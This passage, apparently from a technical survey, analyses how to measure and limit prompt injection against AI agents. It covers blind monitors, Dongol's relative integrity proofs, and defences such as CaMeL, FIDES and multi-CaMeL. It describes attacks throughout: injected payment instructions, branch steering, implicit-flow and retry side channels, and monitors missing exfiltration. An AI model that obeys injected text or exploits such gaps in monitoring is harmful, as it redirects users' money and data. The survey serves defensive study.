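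The designer has to add noise to meet such a criterion while leaving the choice open. Moskowitz and Kang point out that noise hurts performance. In one of their examples, 15 users of a database must all agree before an update goes through, and one of them may be leaking secrets through their votes. Random refusals would hide the signal, but by Moskowitz and Kang's formula, an honest update would need nearly five attempts on average if each user refused 10% of the time.

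Adding noise would reduce the hotel agent's usefulness less. The planner could submit four hotels instead of one, and ordinary software could book one of the four at random. Even if hostile text determined the whole shortlist, the cheating hotel would get the booking only a quarter of the time, and the capacity would fall from four bits to two. With an honest planner, the user would get one of the planner's top four choices instead of its first choice. But an attacker who controlled the shortlist could fill the other three places with the worst hotels, so the user might be no better off.

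### Averages and single attempts

The average, I(X;Y), is also a poor measure when an attacker has only one chance. Smith (2009) argues in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that the usual definitions, which are based on averages, fail to give good guarantees against an attacker who gets one guess at a secret.

A program can leak fewer bits on average than another and still make a secret much easier to guess. Suppose two programs handle a random 64-bit secret. One prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints nothing. The other always prints the last nine bits. On average, the first leaks 8.2 bits and the second leaks 9. An attacker who sees the output can name the whole secret one time in eight with the first program, but only about one time in 36 quadrillion with the second.

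Smith (2011) surveys an alternative based on the probability that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Seeing the output raises that probability by some factor, and the logarithm of that factor is called min-entropy leakage. By this measure, the first program leaks 61 bits and the second leaks 9, which is a much better match for the danger each poses.

The same correction applies to steering. Suppose hostile text takes effect a quarter of the time, and the planner otherwise picks evenly among the 16 hotels. The cheating hotel's chance of getting a booking then rises from 6% to 30%, almost a fivefold increase. The hotel's owner would notice that factor, and its logarithm is 2.2 bits. Averaged over the hotels that might be cheating, I(X;Y) is only 0.4 bits. That is a tenth of the four-bit maximum, which makes the attack look like a near-failure.

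Min-entropy leakage is therefore a better measure of how much control an attacker has. But it still treats all targets alike, even though a fivefold increase in bookings at a mediocre hotel is much less serious than a fivefold increase in payments to a criminal.

### Useful influence and undue influence

Most of this theory deals with secrets, but Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* adapts it to harmful inputs. They measure "contamination", the amount of untrusted information that reaches a trusted output, which they describe as the mirror image of a leak. Chothia, Novakovic and Singh's *Automatically calculating quantitative integrity measures for imperative programs* (2015) extends a software tool to calculate contamination for programs written in a small language. A language model is far too complicated for such a tool, but the hotel example is simple enough to work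 out by hand.

If each of the 16 hotels is equally likely to have the best ratings, an honest planner that always books the best-rated one has a contamination of four bits, because the listings completely determine the booking. A planner that always obeys the hostile listing, where any of the 16 might be the hostile one, also has a contamination of four bits, so the measure can't distinguish the two. The user wants the honest planner's booking to depend on the listings, which is why they used an agent.

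Clarkson and Schneider's other measure, "suppression", does distinguish the two planners. The journal version, *Quantification of integrity* (2014), defines program suppression as the amount of information about the correct output that is lost because of attackers or errors in the program. The honest planner's booking reveals which hotel had the best ratings, so its suppression is zero. If the cheating hotel's identity is unrelated to the ratings, the hijacked planner's booking reveals nothing about which hotel had the best ratings, so all four bits are lost.

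Suppression is hard to use because someone has to know the correct output, and a user who knew the right hotel wouldn't need the agent to find it. Suppression also counts booking the second-best hotel as no better than booking the worst.

Capacity might still serve as a warning sign. Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009), in *Measuring channel capacity to distinguish undue influence*, propose that the amount of influence can help distinguish undue influence from ordinary influence. If an input can set an output only to one of a few expected values, its influence is probably normal, but if it can set the output to almost anything, it may have taken control.

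For an agent, this test would work best on fields that should hardly vary. If the special-requests note usually reads "late arrival" or "quiet room", but a listing can make the planner write any 200 characters there, the listing has far more influence than the task requires. The test does not catch the steered booking, because the task requires four bits of influence and the attacker uses the same four.

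### The worst plan the monitor would approve

The number of bits measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, not how harmful they are. An agent that writes a birthday poem to a private file may have an accept set worth thousands of bits, but the worst result is a bad poem. An agent that can only pay or not pay one particular invoice for 20,000 euros has a ceiling of one bit, but if the invoice is fake and hostile text causes the agent to pay it, the user loses 20,000 euros.

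The accept set gives a more direct limit on harm. Let Loss(p) be how much worse off the user is after plan p than after whatever an honest planner would have done. Since only approved plans run, whatever the text contains,

harm of one decision ≤ the largest Loss(p) among the plans in A(q),

or the loss from doing nothing, if that is greater. The limit holds whether the attacker controls the planner completely or only now and then, and it holds for channels that nobody has thought of, provided they affect nothing except which approved plan runs.

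Reducing the bits lowers this limit only if it removes the plans that could do the most harm. Suppose eight of the 16 hotels in Lisbon offer free cancellation. Restricting the agent to those eight removes one bit, and the worst loss falls from the price of the stay to the trouble of rebooking. Restricting the agent to the eight hotels nearest the station also removes one bit, but the user could still lose the price of the stay on a non-refundable room beside a building site. Removing one disastrous plan from a set of 48 would lower the capacity by only 0.03 bits, but could prevent more harm than either restriction.

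When decisions can combine, the limit has to cover the whole sequence, because a monitor that would reject a transfer of 800 euros may accept two of 400. The limit also covers only the user's own losses. If a hostile listing steers 10,000 users to a slightly worse hotel, the honest hotels lose 10,000 bookings even though each user loses little.

The worst plan in a monitor's accept set is hard to find. A tester can check every combination for a booking call with a few fixed fields, but free text and scripts allow too many. The accept set also includes plans the monitor approves by mistake, as Anthropic's classifier did with the exfiltration attempts it missed in March 2026. A limit enforced by ordinary software, such as a maximum payment or a fixed list of destinations, lowers the worst loss even when the monitor is wrong.

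## When does influence from the text count as an attack?

Noninterference is too strict for a useful agent, which has to let invoices and hotel listings affect what it does. A limit on the worst approved plan avoids this problem, but it treats a booking caused by a hostile listing the same as one caused by an honest listing. To prove that an agent resists prompt injection, someone first has to define which influence counts as an attack.

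The older way to decide whether influence from the text counts as an attack is to list the permitted influences in a written policy. In two papers from November 2026, Dongol develops the alternative of comparing the agent with a reference agent that never obeys injected instructions.

### Exceptions written into a policy

Ordinary software had this problem long before agents did. A login page has to reveal whether a password was correct, which is a fact about a secret, and an online shop has to act on what strangers type. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, describe the usual remedy of marking each exception in the program's code. Declassification marks a place where the program may release a secret, and endorsement marks one where it may trust outside data.

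Untrusted data can also undermine a declassification. In an example from Askarov and Myers, a service must keep new data secret until an embargo ends. It declassifies the data if the time stated in a request is later than the end of the embargo. The policy permits this release, but a requester who can state any time can get the data early. One repair is a checked endorsement, in which the program treats the stated time as trusted only after confirming that it is in the past.

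*The LLMbda Calculus* applies endorsement to agents. In its example, a model sorts an email into a category, which the agent uses as the subject of its reply. The email tool would reject the category because it comes from a stranger's text. The program therefore maps the model's answer to one of n fixed tags and endorses the result. The email's author can then influence the subject by at most log2(n) bits.

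An agent needs new endorsements for each request. In Randori, the agent in *The LLMbda Calculus*, the planner writes them after receiving the request but before reading any outside text. For example, if a user asks Randori to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the planner has to endorse those details because the payment tool rejects untrusted data.

The endorsements seem to make Randori more useful. On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in what an agent reads, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with one model and 31 with another, compared with 30 and 26 without endorsements. There were only 16 different tasks, so these differences could be due to chance. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs with endorsements and in none of 864 without, too few successes to compare the rates. Strict policies can reduce task completion much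 more. CaMeL, which labels data by its source, completed 32 and 34 of 48 runs with its policy checks off, but only 18 with them on.

A planner can also endorse the wrong thing. If it endorses the payment details on a website, it accepts any account number put there by the site's owner or by someone who has broken into the site.

### A reference agent that never obeys

Dongol starts from an agent in which a blind planner writes the plan and trusted software carries it out. A model handles the steps that need language, such as summarising an email, and may follow instructions in the text it reads. A monitor allows or denies each tool call and each read, and it decides on a read without seeing the content.

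The reference agent runs the same plan as the real agent under the same monitor, but its model reads untrusted text only as data and never follows instructions in it. Its behaviour takes the place of a written policy. Influence from hostile text counts as an attack if it gets the real agent to do something the reference agent could never do.

The definitions assume the worst case, in which the attacker decides which text the real agent's model treats as an instruction and when the model follows it. A proof that covers every such choice applies whether the model is easily fooled or resists nearly every attack.

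The approach needs a fixed plan for a reference agent to run, so Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes. Chrome's agent and Claude Code both choose calls this way, so the theorems don't apply to them directly.

### Relative security

The earlier of the two papers deals with leaks. An agent has relative security if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent.

For a run r, let Sec(r) be the secrets that the agent reads, Act(r) the text that the attacker supplies, and Obs(r) what the attacker sees, such as messages from the agent. If the attacker supplies the same text in two runs but sees different things, the difference reveals something about the secrets. Relative security requires that for any two runs r1 and r2 of the real agent with

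Act(r1) = Act(r2) and Obs(r1) ≠ Obs(r2)

the reference agent has two runs s1 and s2, starting from the same memory as r1 and r2, with

Sec(s1) = Sec(r1), Sec(s2) = Sec(r2), Act(s1) = Act(s2) and Obs(s1) ≠ Obs(s2).

The attacker's text in the reference runs can differ from the text in the real runs. Suppose a user lets an agent send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, and an injected instruction gets the agent to send it. The sender could have got the calendar from the reference agent with an ordinary meeting request, so they gained nothing from the injection. But if the injection also gets the agent to send a password-reset code, the agent fails the test, because no email would make the reference agent send that.

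Relative security considers which secrets an attacker can tell apart and ignores how much the attacker learns at once. Dongol imagines a reference agent that tells a stranger whether a guess at a secret is right. For any two secrets, some guess gets a different answer for each, so an agent that obeys an instruction to reveal the whole secret still meets the definition. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rules out such an agent by requiring that the reference agent's input not depend on the secrets.

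### Relative integrity and the four invoices

The later paper shifts the focus from what an agent reveals to what it does. An agent has relative integrity if everything an attacker can make it do is something the reference agent could also have done for the same user.

Let T(r) be the trusted inputs of a run, such as the user's request. Let TE(r) be the trusted inputs together with the agent's effects, such as payments and messages, in the order in which they happen. Dongol requires that for any two runs r1 and r2 of the real agent with

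T(r1) = T(r2) and TE(r1) ≠ TE(r2)

the reference agent has runs s1 and s2, again from the same starting memory, with

TE(s1) = TE(r1) and TE(s2) = TE(r2).

The condition on r1 and r2 picks out cases where the user's input was the same but the agent behaved differently, normally because of untrusted text. An agent that always pays two people, whatever the invoice contains, passes the test because no outsider controls this bug. Order matters because an attacker could do harm by delaying a payment until after the user has cancelled it. Random variation in a real model can make an agent fail the test without any attack, so Dongol describes a variant that holds the model's random choices fixed.

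Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The plan is to read the invoice and make one payment of the stated amount to the stated payee. The table shows what happens with four versions of a £100 invoice if the agent obeys any instruction it finds in them.

| Instruction in the invoice | What the real agent does | Could the reference agent do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pays Bob £100 | Yes, from this invoice |
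| Change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory £100 | Yes, from an invoice that names Mallory as payee |
| Pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Makes two payments | No, because the plan makes only one |
| Delete the email afterwards | Pays Bob £100 and deletes the email | No, because the plan deletes nothing |

The reference agent can make any single payment, because an invoice can name any payee and any amount. Its possible effects are the lists [pay(x, a)] for every payee x and amount a. The changed payee leads to [pay(Mallory, 100)], which is one of these lists. Whoever wrote the instruction could have put Mallory's name in the payee field instead, so the agent gave the attacker nothing new by obeying it. The extra payment leads to a list of two payments, which no invoice can make the reference agent produce.

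The result of the test does not depend on the size of the loss. An agent that redirects a £10,000 payment passes, but one that adds a second payment of one penny fails.

The steered booking in Lisbon isn't an attack by this definition either, if the plan is to read the 40 listings, ask a model which hotel suits the user best, and book that one. The reference agent would book the cheating hotel if the listings made it look best, so an instruction that leads to the same booking doesn't count. An instruction that also got the agent to book a second hotel would be an attack.

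A blind monitor that knows the plan can enforce relative integrity. In the invoice example, it could allow only one payment, without reading the invoice. More generally, if the accept set contains only sequences that the reference agent could produce from the same trusted inputs, the agent has relative integrity whatever the hidden text contains.

### Relative robustness

An agent can have relative security without relative integrity, or the reverse. In one AgentDojo task, a bill contains an instruction for the agent to make an extra payment to the attacker. The payment reveals no secret, so relative security holds, but relative integrity fails. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email led the assistant to put the user's data in the web address of an image. In Dongol's model, relative security fails, but relative integrity holds because an honest email could have contained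 the same address.

An agent can have both relative security and relative integrity and still be vulnerable. Dongol describes a support desk that should release order details only to a customer who quotes the right credential. A model judges whether the customer's email contains the credential, and an attacker who doesn't know it persuades the model that the email does. Relative security holds because the reference agent also confirms whether an email contains the right credential. Relative integrity holds because the reference agent would send the same details to a customer who quoted the credential. But the attacker's email works whatever the credential is, and no single email could do that with the reference agent.

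Relative robustness rules this out. It requires relative integrity, and it adds to the definition of relative security the condition that

TE(s1) = TE(r1) and TE(s2) = TE(r2).

The same two reference runs then have to match both the leak and the effects. Dongol proves that the support desk has relative robustness exactly when its model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials.

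Models do make this mistake. In recorded attacks from Tensor Trust, a game in which players protect accounts with secret access codes, players tried one short input on 77 accounts whose defences otherwise worked. It opened 43 of them, which used 36 different codes. The fix is to have the model only extract the credential from the email and let ordinary code compare it with the right one.

### Taking tools away at the first read

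The fence theorem is the most general positive result in the two papers. A fence is a rule by which the monitor takes tools away from the agent as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. If the fence covers every tool that an injected instruction could call, and no later input from the user gives those tools back, then the agent has relative security, relative integrity and relative robustness. This holds for any plan and however the model selects which instructions to obey. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

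The proof compares the two agents step by step. Before the first read, the model has no injected instructions to follow, so the agents behave identically. After that read, any injected call is for a tool the agent no longer has. The monitor denies the call without changing its own state, and the real agent resumes the plan where it left off. The reference agent waits during that step, so both agents produce the same effects in the same order.

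The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each injected instruction leads to a single tool call and cannot alter the agent's stored data.
- The moments at which the model obeys do not depend on the user's secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- Every tool call and every read goes through the monitor.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that go through, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor denies.
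- The attacker cannot write to sources that the agent treats as trusted, such as the user's messages.
- If the agent runs indefinitely, the model does not go on obeying injected instructions for ever.

The theorem also does not cover wrong answers. If the plan asks a model to choose a hotel and then books that hotel, hostile text can corrupt the choice without calling any tool.

The fence has to be in effect by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol shows that if an agent reads an email and only later locks its tools, the model can act on the email before the tools are locked.

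A fence can also block the user's own task. If the monitor takes away the payment tool when the agent opens Bob's invoice, the agent can't pay Mallory, but it can't pay Bob either. Comparing the agent with the reference agent doesn't reveal this problem, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same tools. A monitor that denied every call would pass all three tests.

A narrower rule that allows payments only to the user's known billers does less damage, because it blocks payments to Mallory while still letting Bob get his money. However, an injected instruction could cause the agent to pay a known biller twice.

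### Approving a tool or an exact call

The monitor can also require the user's approval each time the agent uses a tool, instead of taking the tool away. In an example that Dongol calls Tool Approval, an agent reads an email, the user approves a reply, and the agent sends it. The approval covers the next message the agent sends, whatever its contents. If the agent obeys an injected instruction after the approval but before sending the planned reply, it can send the user's private data to the attacker. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user wanted.

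In Call Approval, the user approves the exact contents of the reply, and the approval works once. The monitor denies any injected message that differs from the approved reply. An injected message with identical contents can go out, but it uses up the approval, so the planned reply can't be sent and the recipient still gets one message with the right contents. Dongol proves all three properties for this agent, provided the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions.

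The timing of a message can still reveal information about private data. Suppose the model obeys an instruction to send the private data. If the data is identical to the approved reply, the monitor allows the message, which goes out one step early. If the data differs, the monitor denies the message, and the reply goes out at the planned step. The recipient gets the same message in both cases but can tell from when it arrives whether the private data matches the reply. The reference agent never reveals this, so relative security fails against an attacker who can observe timing. Holding each approved message until a fixed time should prevent this.

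The proof also treats the approved reply as a trusted input, so it doesn't cover cases where the hostile text has already influenced the user's choice.

### Permissions that the text cannot widen

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, return to written permissions, but define them by effects instead of tools. Before the agent starts, a trusted service issues a grant for the task. The grant contains a set C of permitted effects, such as sending a certain report to a certain person or spending up to $50. Each tool has a contract, which gives, for any call c, a set κ(c) of all the effects the call could have. The system allows the call only if

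κ(c) ⊆ C

which means that the grant permits everything the call could do.

The resulting theorem is that "data cannot widen authority". Every effect the system permits is in C, whatever the untrusted text contains. The text can't enlarge C because the grant and the contracts reach the checker through signed channels. Similarly, the text can't enlarge a blind monitor's accept set.

In Wei and Xiong's example, a user asks an agent to send an expense summary to their manager, and one of the receipts contains an instruction to copy in a colleague. The user's grant doesn't cover sending the summary to the colleague, so the system blocks the call. But if a looser grant had named both people as possible recipients, the instruction on the receipt could have caused the summary to go to the colleague.

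Even if a grant fixes every detail of every permitted call, the text can still influence which of those calls the agent makes, how many times, in what order, and whether it finishes the task, as Wei and Xiong point out. To limit repetition, the system can reserve money from a fixed budget before each payment, so the total never exceeds the budget. A grant can also name the source that may settle an open choice. In the expense example, the staff directory is allowed to determine the recipient, but a receipt is not. The theorem limits only the set of permitted effects, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent follows this rule.

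The guarantee also depends on accurate contracts. If a hotel's booking tool signs guests up for a paid membership and its contract omits this, the user can pay for something the grant doesn't cover. Wei and Xiong specify their system but have not measured how it performs in use.

Checking a payment against a grant can give the opposite result from comparing it with a reference agent's. If the grant allows payments only to Bob, the system blocks a payment to the changed payee, even though the agent that made it would have relative integrity. A second payment to Bob violates relative integrity, but the grant would permit it unless it also limited the number of payments or their total amount. The user has to know whom to pay to write the grant, while the comparison with a reference agent requires only the plan.

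### When the user pays a fraudster

An agent with relative integrity can still send a user's £100 to Mallory, so it may seem perverse to call it secure. Dongol replies that the weakness lies in the reference agent and that developers should fix it there, for example by changing the plan. If the plan is to pay whoever an invoice names, an ordinary forged invoice can divert the money without any injected instruction, so training the model to ignore injected instructions wouldn't help.

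This division of labour lets a developer deal with lies and injected instructions separately. The developer can add a check to the plan that enforces a rule, such as paying only the user's contacts, and verify it on the reference agent, where injected instructions have no effect. If every run of the reference agent obeys the rule, relative integrity guarantees that an attacker can't make the real agent break it.

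But a rule about contacts is a written policy, and the comparison was supposed to make written policies unnecessary. The rule may be simpler than a full list of exceptions, since it only has to deal with false data, but someone still has to specify what a legitimate payee is. Such a rule wouldn't help in Lisbon, because all 16 hotels are legitimate.

Dongol's definition has a further problem when many people write the untrusted text. It treats all of the text as the attacker's, so the reference agent may read 40 completely different listings to reproduce a steered booking, although a real hotel owner controls only one. Suppose an honest agent chooses mainly by guest ratings, which the owner can't edit. No ordinary change to the owner's listing, even a lie, would win the booking, but an injected instruction might. If it did, the agent would still have relative integrity under the definition.

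A stricter test would hold the other 39 listings fixed and vary only the owner's. The steered booking would then count as an attack unless different text in that listing could have led the reference agent to the same hotel. An analyst could use this test to judge an agent's design, but a blind monitor couldn't use it to judge a particular booking because the result depends on the other listings, which the monitor can't see.

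## Is it safer to fix the plan before the text is read?

A monitor that never sees untrusted text checks plans from a model that may already have followed hostile instructions in that text. A designer can instead hide the text from the planner. If the planner never reads a hotel's listing, the listing can't cause it to email anyone's passport details. But another component still has to read the listings, and its answers affect the booking.

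### Two models and a controller

The best-known design of this kind is the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison (2023) described in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Like the agents of Jacob and colleagues, it has a privileged model that chooses the actions and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and carries values between the two models.

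Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller commands to fetch the email, store it as VAR1, and get a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and shows it to the user on the privileged model's command. The privileged model receives only the two variable names, so an instruction in the email can't reach it.

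Willison allows one exception. The quarantined model may pass back a choice from a fixed list, once the controller has checked that the answer is on the list. (The restricted data types of Jacob and colleagues extend this exception to numbers.)

The pattern protects the choice of steps but not the values that go into them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits Google DeepMind with finding this flaw. In DeepMind's example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document Bob had requested at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract them. Hostile text in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the privileged model's plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

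### How CaMeL labels values

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), adds a check on those values. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. To send Bob a reminder, for example, the program fetches the latest email, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's address in it, and calls the email tool with that address.

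A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a tagged value inherits its tags, so Bob's address has the same untrusted origin as the email that contained it. Each tool can have a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function that the interpreter evaluates when the program calls the tool. The policy for sending email might allow a known address and require the user's approval for any other.

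*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many input tokens. Somebody has to write and maintain its policies, which CaMeL's developers acknowledge is a burden.

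### How FIDES decides what the planner may see

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance. In FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the planner chooses one step at a time, as usual, but the system hides untrusted results from the planner. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

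When FIDES combines two values, the result is untrusted if either was, and only people who could read both may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two.

The planner's conversation has labels too. If any part of a tool's result is less trusted than the conversation, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner still sees any trusted parts. It can then pass the hidden value to another tool, or ask a quarantined model a question about it. If the planner reads the variable's contents directly, the whole conversation becomes untrusted.

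FIDES checks a policy before each tool call. The basic policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if trusted data led to both the call and its arguments. It allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. A designer can relax the first rule, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but letting the message text come from a web search.

This resembles MITRE's less strict integrity policy, under which a program that read untrusted data lost access. FIDES can use the variables to postpone that loss, often until the task is finished.

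Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. But the checks halved the ordinary planner's task completion rate, from 84% to 42% averaged over the benchmark's four environments. FIDES completed 50% with the checks on, so hiding the text recovered only a fifth of that loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary planner doubled to 16 percentage points.

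All of this relies on correct labels at the start. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

### What hostile text can no longer do

Security researchers call the main gain control-flow integrity. Which tools an agent can call, in what order and under what conditions, depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Dongol reaches the same conclusion for a formal model of dual-LLM agents, in which an injection can add no call to the plan. (Dongol's fence theorem achieves something similar by taking tools away at the first read.)

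Fixing the plan before the untrusted text is read gives a stronger assurance than a blind monitor can give in practice. The monitor may fail to recognise a harmful step, but if the fixed plan has no step that sends email, the interpreter cannot send email, however persuasive the text is.

Even when the plan is fixed, untrusted text can still supply the arguments for its tool calls. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested agents running GPT-5.2 against attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence and 25.0% of the time with CaMeL's isolation but no policies. Turning the policies on lowered the rate only to 23.1%, because CaMeL's code dropped the untrusted tag when the quarantined model extracted a value. Developers could fix that bug, but the 25.0% rate is harder to reduce because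 isolation alone doesn't stop the quarantined model from returning a wrong answer.

### Steering the branches of a fixed plan

A plan can also contain choices that depend on what the agent finds. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (January 2026) studied an extreme case, agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally needs to see the screen before every action, which seems to rule out a planner that never sees it.

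Their solution is to have the planner write one large program in advance, with a branch for every situation it can foresee. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined model checks the description against a condition in the program, such as whether the login page is open, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

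On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically graded tasks without isolation. With isolation, it completed 31 of those 109 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. Achieving the second figure in practice would require someone to tell which attempt succeeded. That figure may also overstate how well the design preserves performance, because the agent without isolation was limited to 15 steps and scored well below its published result.

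Foerster and colleagues report that isolation improved the performance of UI-TARS, a small open model, by 19%. However, that comparison allows the isolated agent three attempts and apparently allows the undefended agent only one. On first attempts, the isolated agent completed 51 of 339 tasks, down from 60 without isolation.

Isolation prevented attackers from adding actions, but it did not stop what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker uses part of a web page to make the vision model give a false answer, which sends the agent down a branch the attacker prefers. The planner wrote that branch for an innocent purpose, but the attacker can use it to send the agent to a malicious site.

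The researchers tried two countermeasures, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model confirm the first one's answer, but attacks got past both. Broader checks raised more false alarms on ordinary tasks, while narrower ones let more attacks through. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because a policy depends on what an action means, and the position of a click on the screen doesn't show that.

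Some branches are harder to steer than others. One false answer may be enough to deceive the agent during a routine that appears in nearly every plan, but steering a money transfer could take several false answers that all fit the same plan.

### When the branch not taken decides

Labels can miss this kind of influence. Suppose a user has already booked a room, and the agent checks a notice on the hotel's website:

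```
closed = ask_quarantined("Is the hotel closed?", notice)
if closed:
    cancel_booking()
```

The call to cancel has no arguments, so no untrusted value enters it. A system that only follows data from one value to the next would miss the problem, yet the notice determines whether the agent cancels. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. CaMeL can catch it by treating everything inside the branch as dependent on "closed". FIDES leaves implicit flows out of its secrecy guarantee because Costa and colleagues think blocking them all would rule out too many tool calls.

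A slightly longer program is harder to deal with:

```
keep = True
cancel = True
if closed:
    keep = False
if keep:
    cancel = False
if cancel:
    cancel_booking()
```

If the hotel is closed, the first branch sets "keep" to false and labels it untrusted. The second branch then doesn't run, so "cancel" is still true and still labeled trusted. The agent cancels the booking based on a value that looks trusted. If the hotel is open, "keep" stays true, the second branch sets "cancel" to false, and the booking stays in place. "Cancel" always ends up equal to "closed", but its label never shows the connection, because an interpreter that adds labels as it runs can't label an assignment that it skips.

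*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which introduced the LLMbda calculus, uses a version of this program to show that CaMeL can reveal whether a bank balance is above a threshold. The program has been known since the 1970s. Hostile text can't introduce such a program, because a blind planner writes the code before the text is read. The planner might still write a program with the same structure by accident.

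### Side channels and retries

CaMeL's developers concluded that their system "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks". According to Narisetty and colleagues, the developers demonstrated two working side channels against it and discussed a third, based on timing, that their implementation reduces. One of the working channels passes information through indirect dependencies. The other uses errors, which an attacker can trigger to stop the program at a point that reveals information.

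An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit about the secret per run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes returning success and failure in the same form, so that the program continues the same way in both cases. It also proposes running tool calls on a fixed schedule to hide timing.

A one-bit leak matters more if an attacker can repeat it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL retries a failed program in a loop that its labels don't cover. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so a series of retries could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

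Randori, the agent written in the LLMbda calculus, avoids this by first testing and repairing its program in a simulated world, where no tool returns real untrusted text. The agent runs the program on real data only after accepting it, and doesn't rewrite it from then on.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

The calculus handles the skipped assignment by stopping the run. When a branch that depends on untrusted data would change something trusted, the interpreter halts instead of changing the label. In the cancellation program, it halts at the first branch if the hotel is closed. The notice can no longer cause a cancellation, but it can still determine whether the run finishes.

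Garby and colleagues therefore prove a property that allows for this, called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Consider an observer who sees only trusted results, and two runs that differ only in their untrusted text. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities that the observer sees result x in each run. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, because a run may stop without a result. Strict noninterference would require P(x) = Q(x) for every x. The weaker property requires only that some set of numbers W(x), adding up to at most 1, satisfies

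P(x) ≤ W(x) and Q(x) ≤ W(x) for every x.

Suppose that with honest text, an agent books hotel A half the time and hotel B half the time. If hostile text halts every run that would have booked A, the agent still books B half the time. The property allows this, because W can be one half for each hotel. Hostile text that made the agent book B every time would violate the property, because W would have to be at least one half for A and at least 1 for B, which adds up to more than 1.

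The property also limits the effect the text can have by halting runs. The total variation distance between P and Q is at most the average of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing, so P and Q are identical if both runs always finish.

The proof compares the real program with an imaginary one that skips every step that depends on untrusted data. The imaginary program behaves the same way whatever the text contains, and it finishes at least as often as the real one, so its probabilities can serve as W. The proof covers every program in the calculus, including agents that write and run their own code.

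If the booking tool accepts only trusted arguments, the planner has to endorse any hotel that a model picks from the listings, and the theorem then doesn't limit which hotel the text can lead the model to pick. A second theorem, which still holds after endorsement, guarantees that endorsing untrusted data can't cause secrets to leak.

### When one blind planner instructs another

Keeping untrusted text out of view can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read job applications from a database, one sent notifications, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants.

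The coordinating agent's planner never saw the applications. But its program inserted the summary into the instruction for the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. An injected sentence in the database therefore reached a planner that was not supposed to see untrusted text, and the notification agent also sent the applicants' data to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents loses control-flow integrity as soon as one tool returns untrusted data.

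Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so values derived from that output must be passed as variables, with their labels attached. The receiving planner can refer to these variables by name but can't read them.

The researchers ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with no policies in any of the agents. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so its results can't be used to judge the defence.

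On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the two reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the agent needed a step that was missing from the plan it had already committed to. Branch steering is still possible, and multi-CaMeL has the same problem with skipped assignments.

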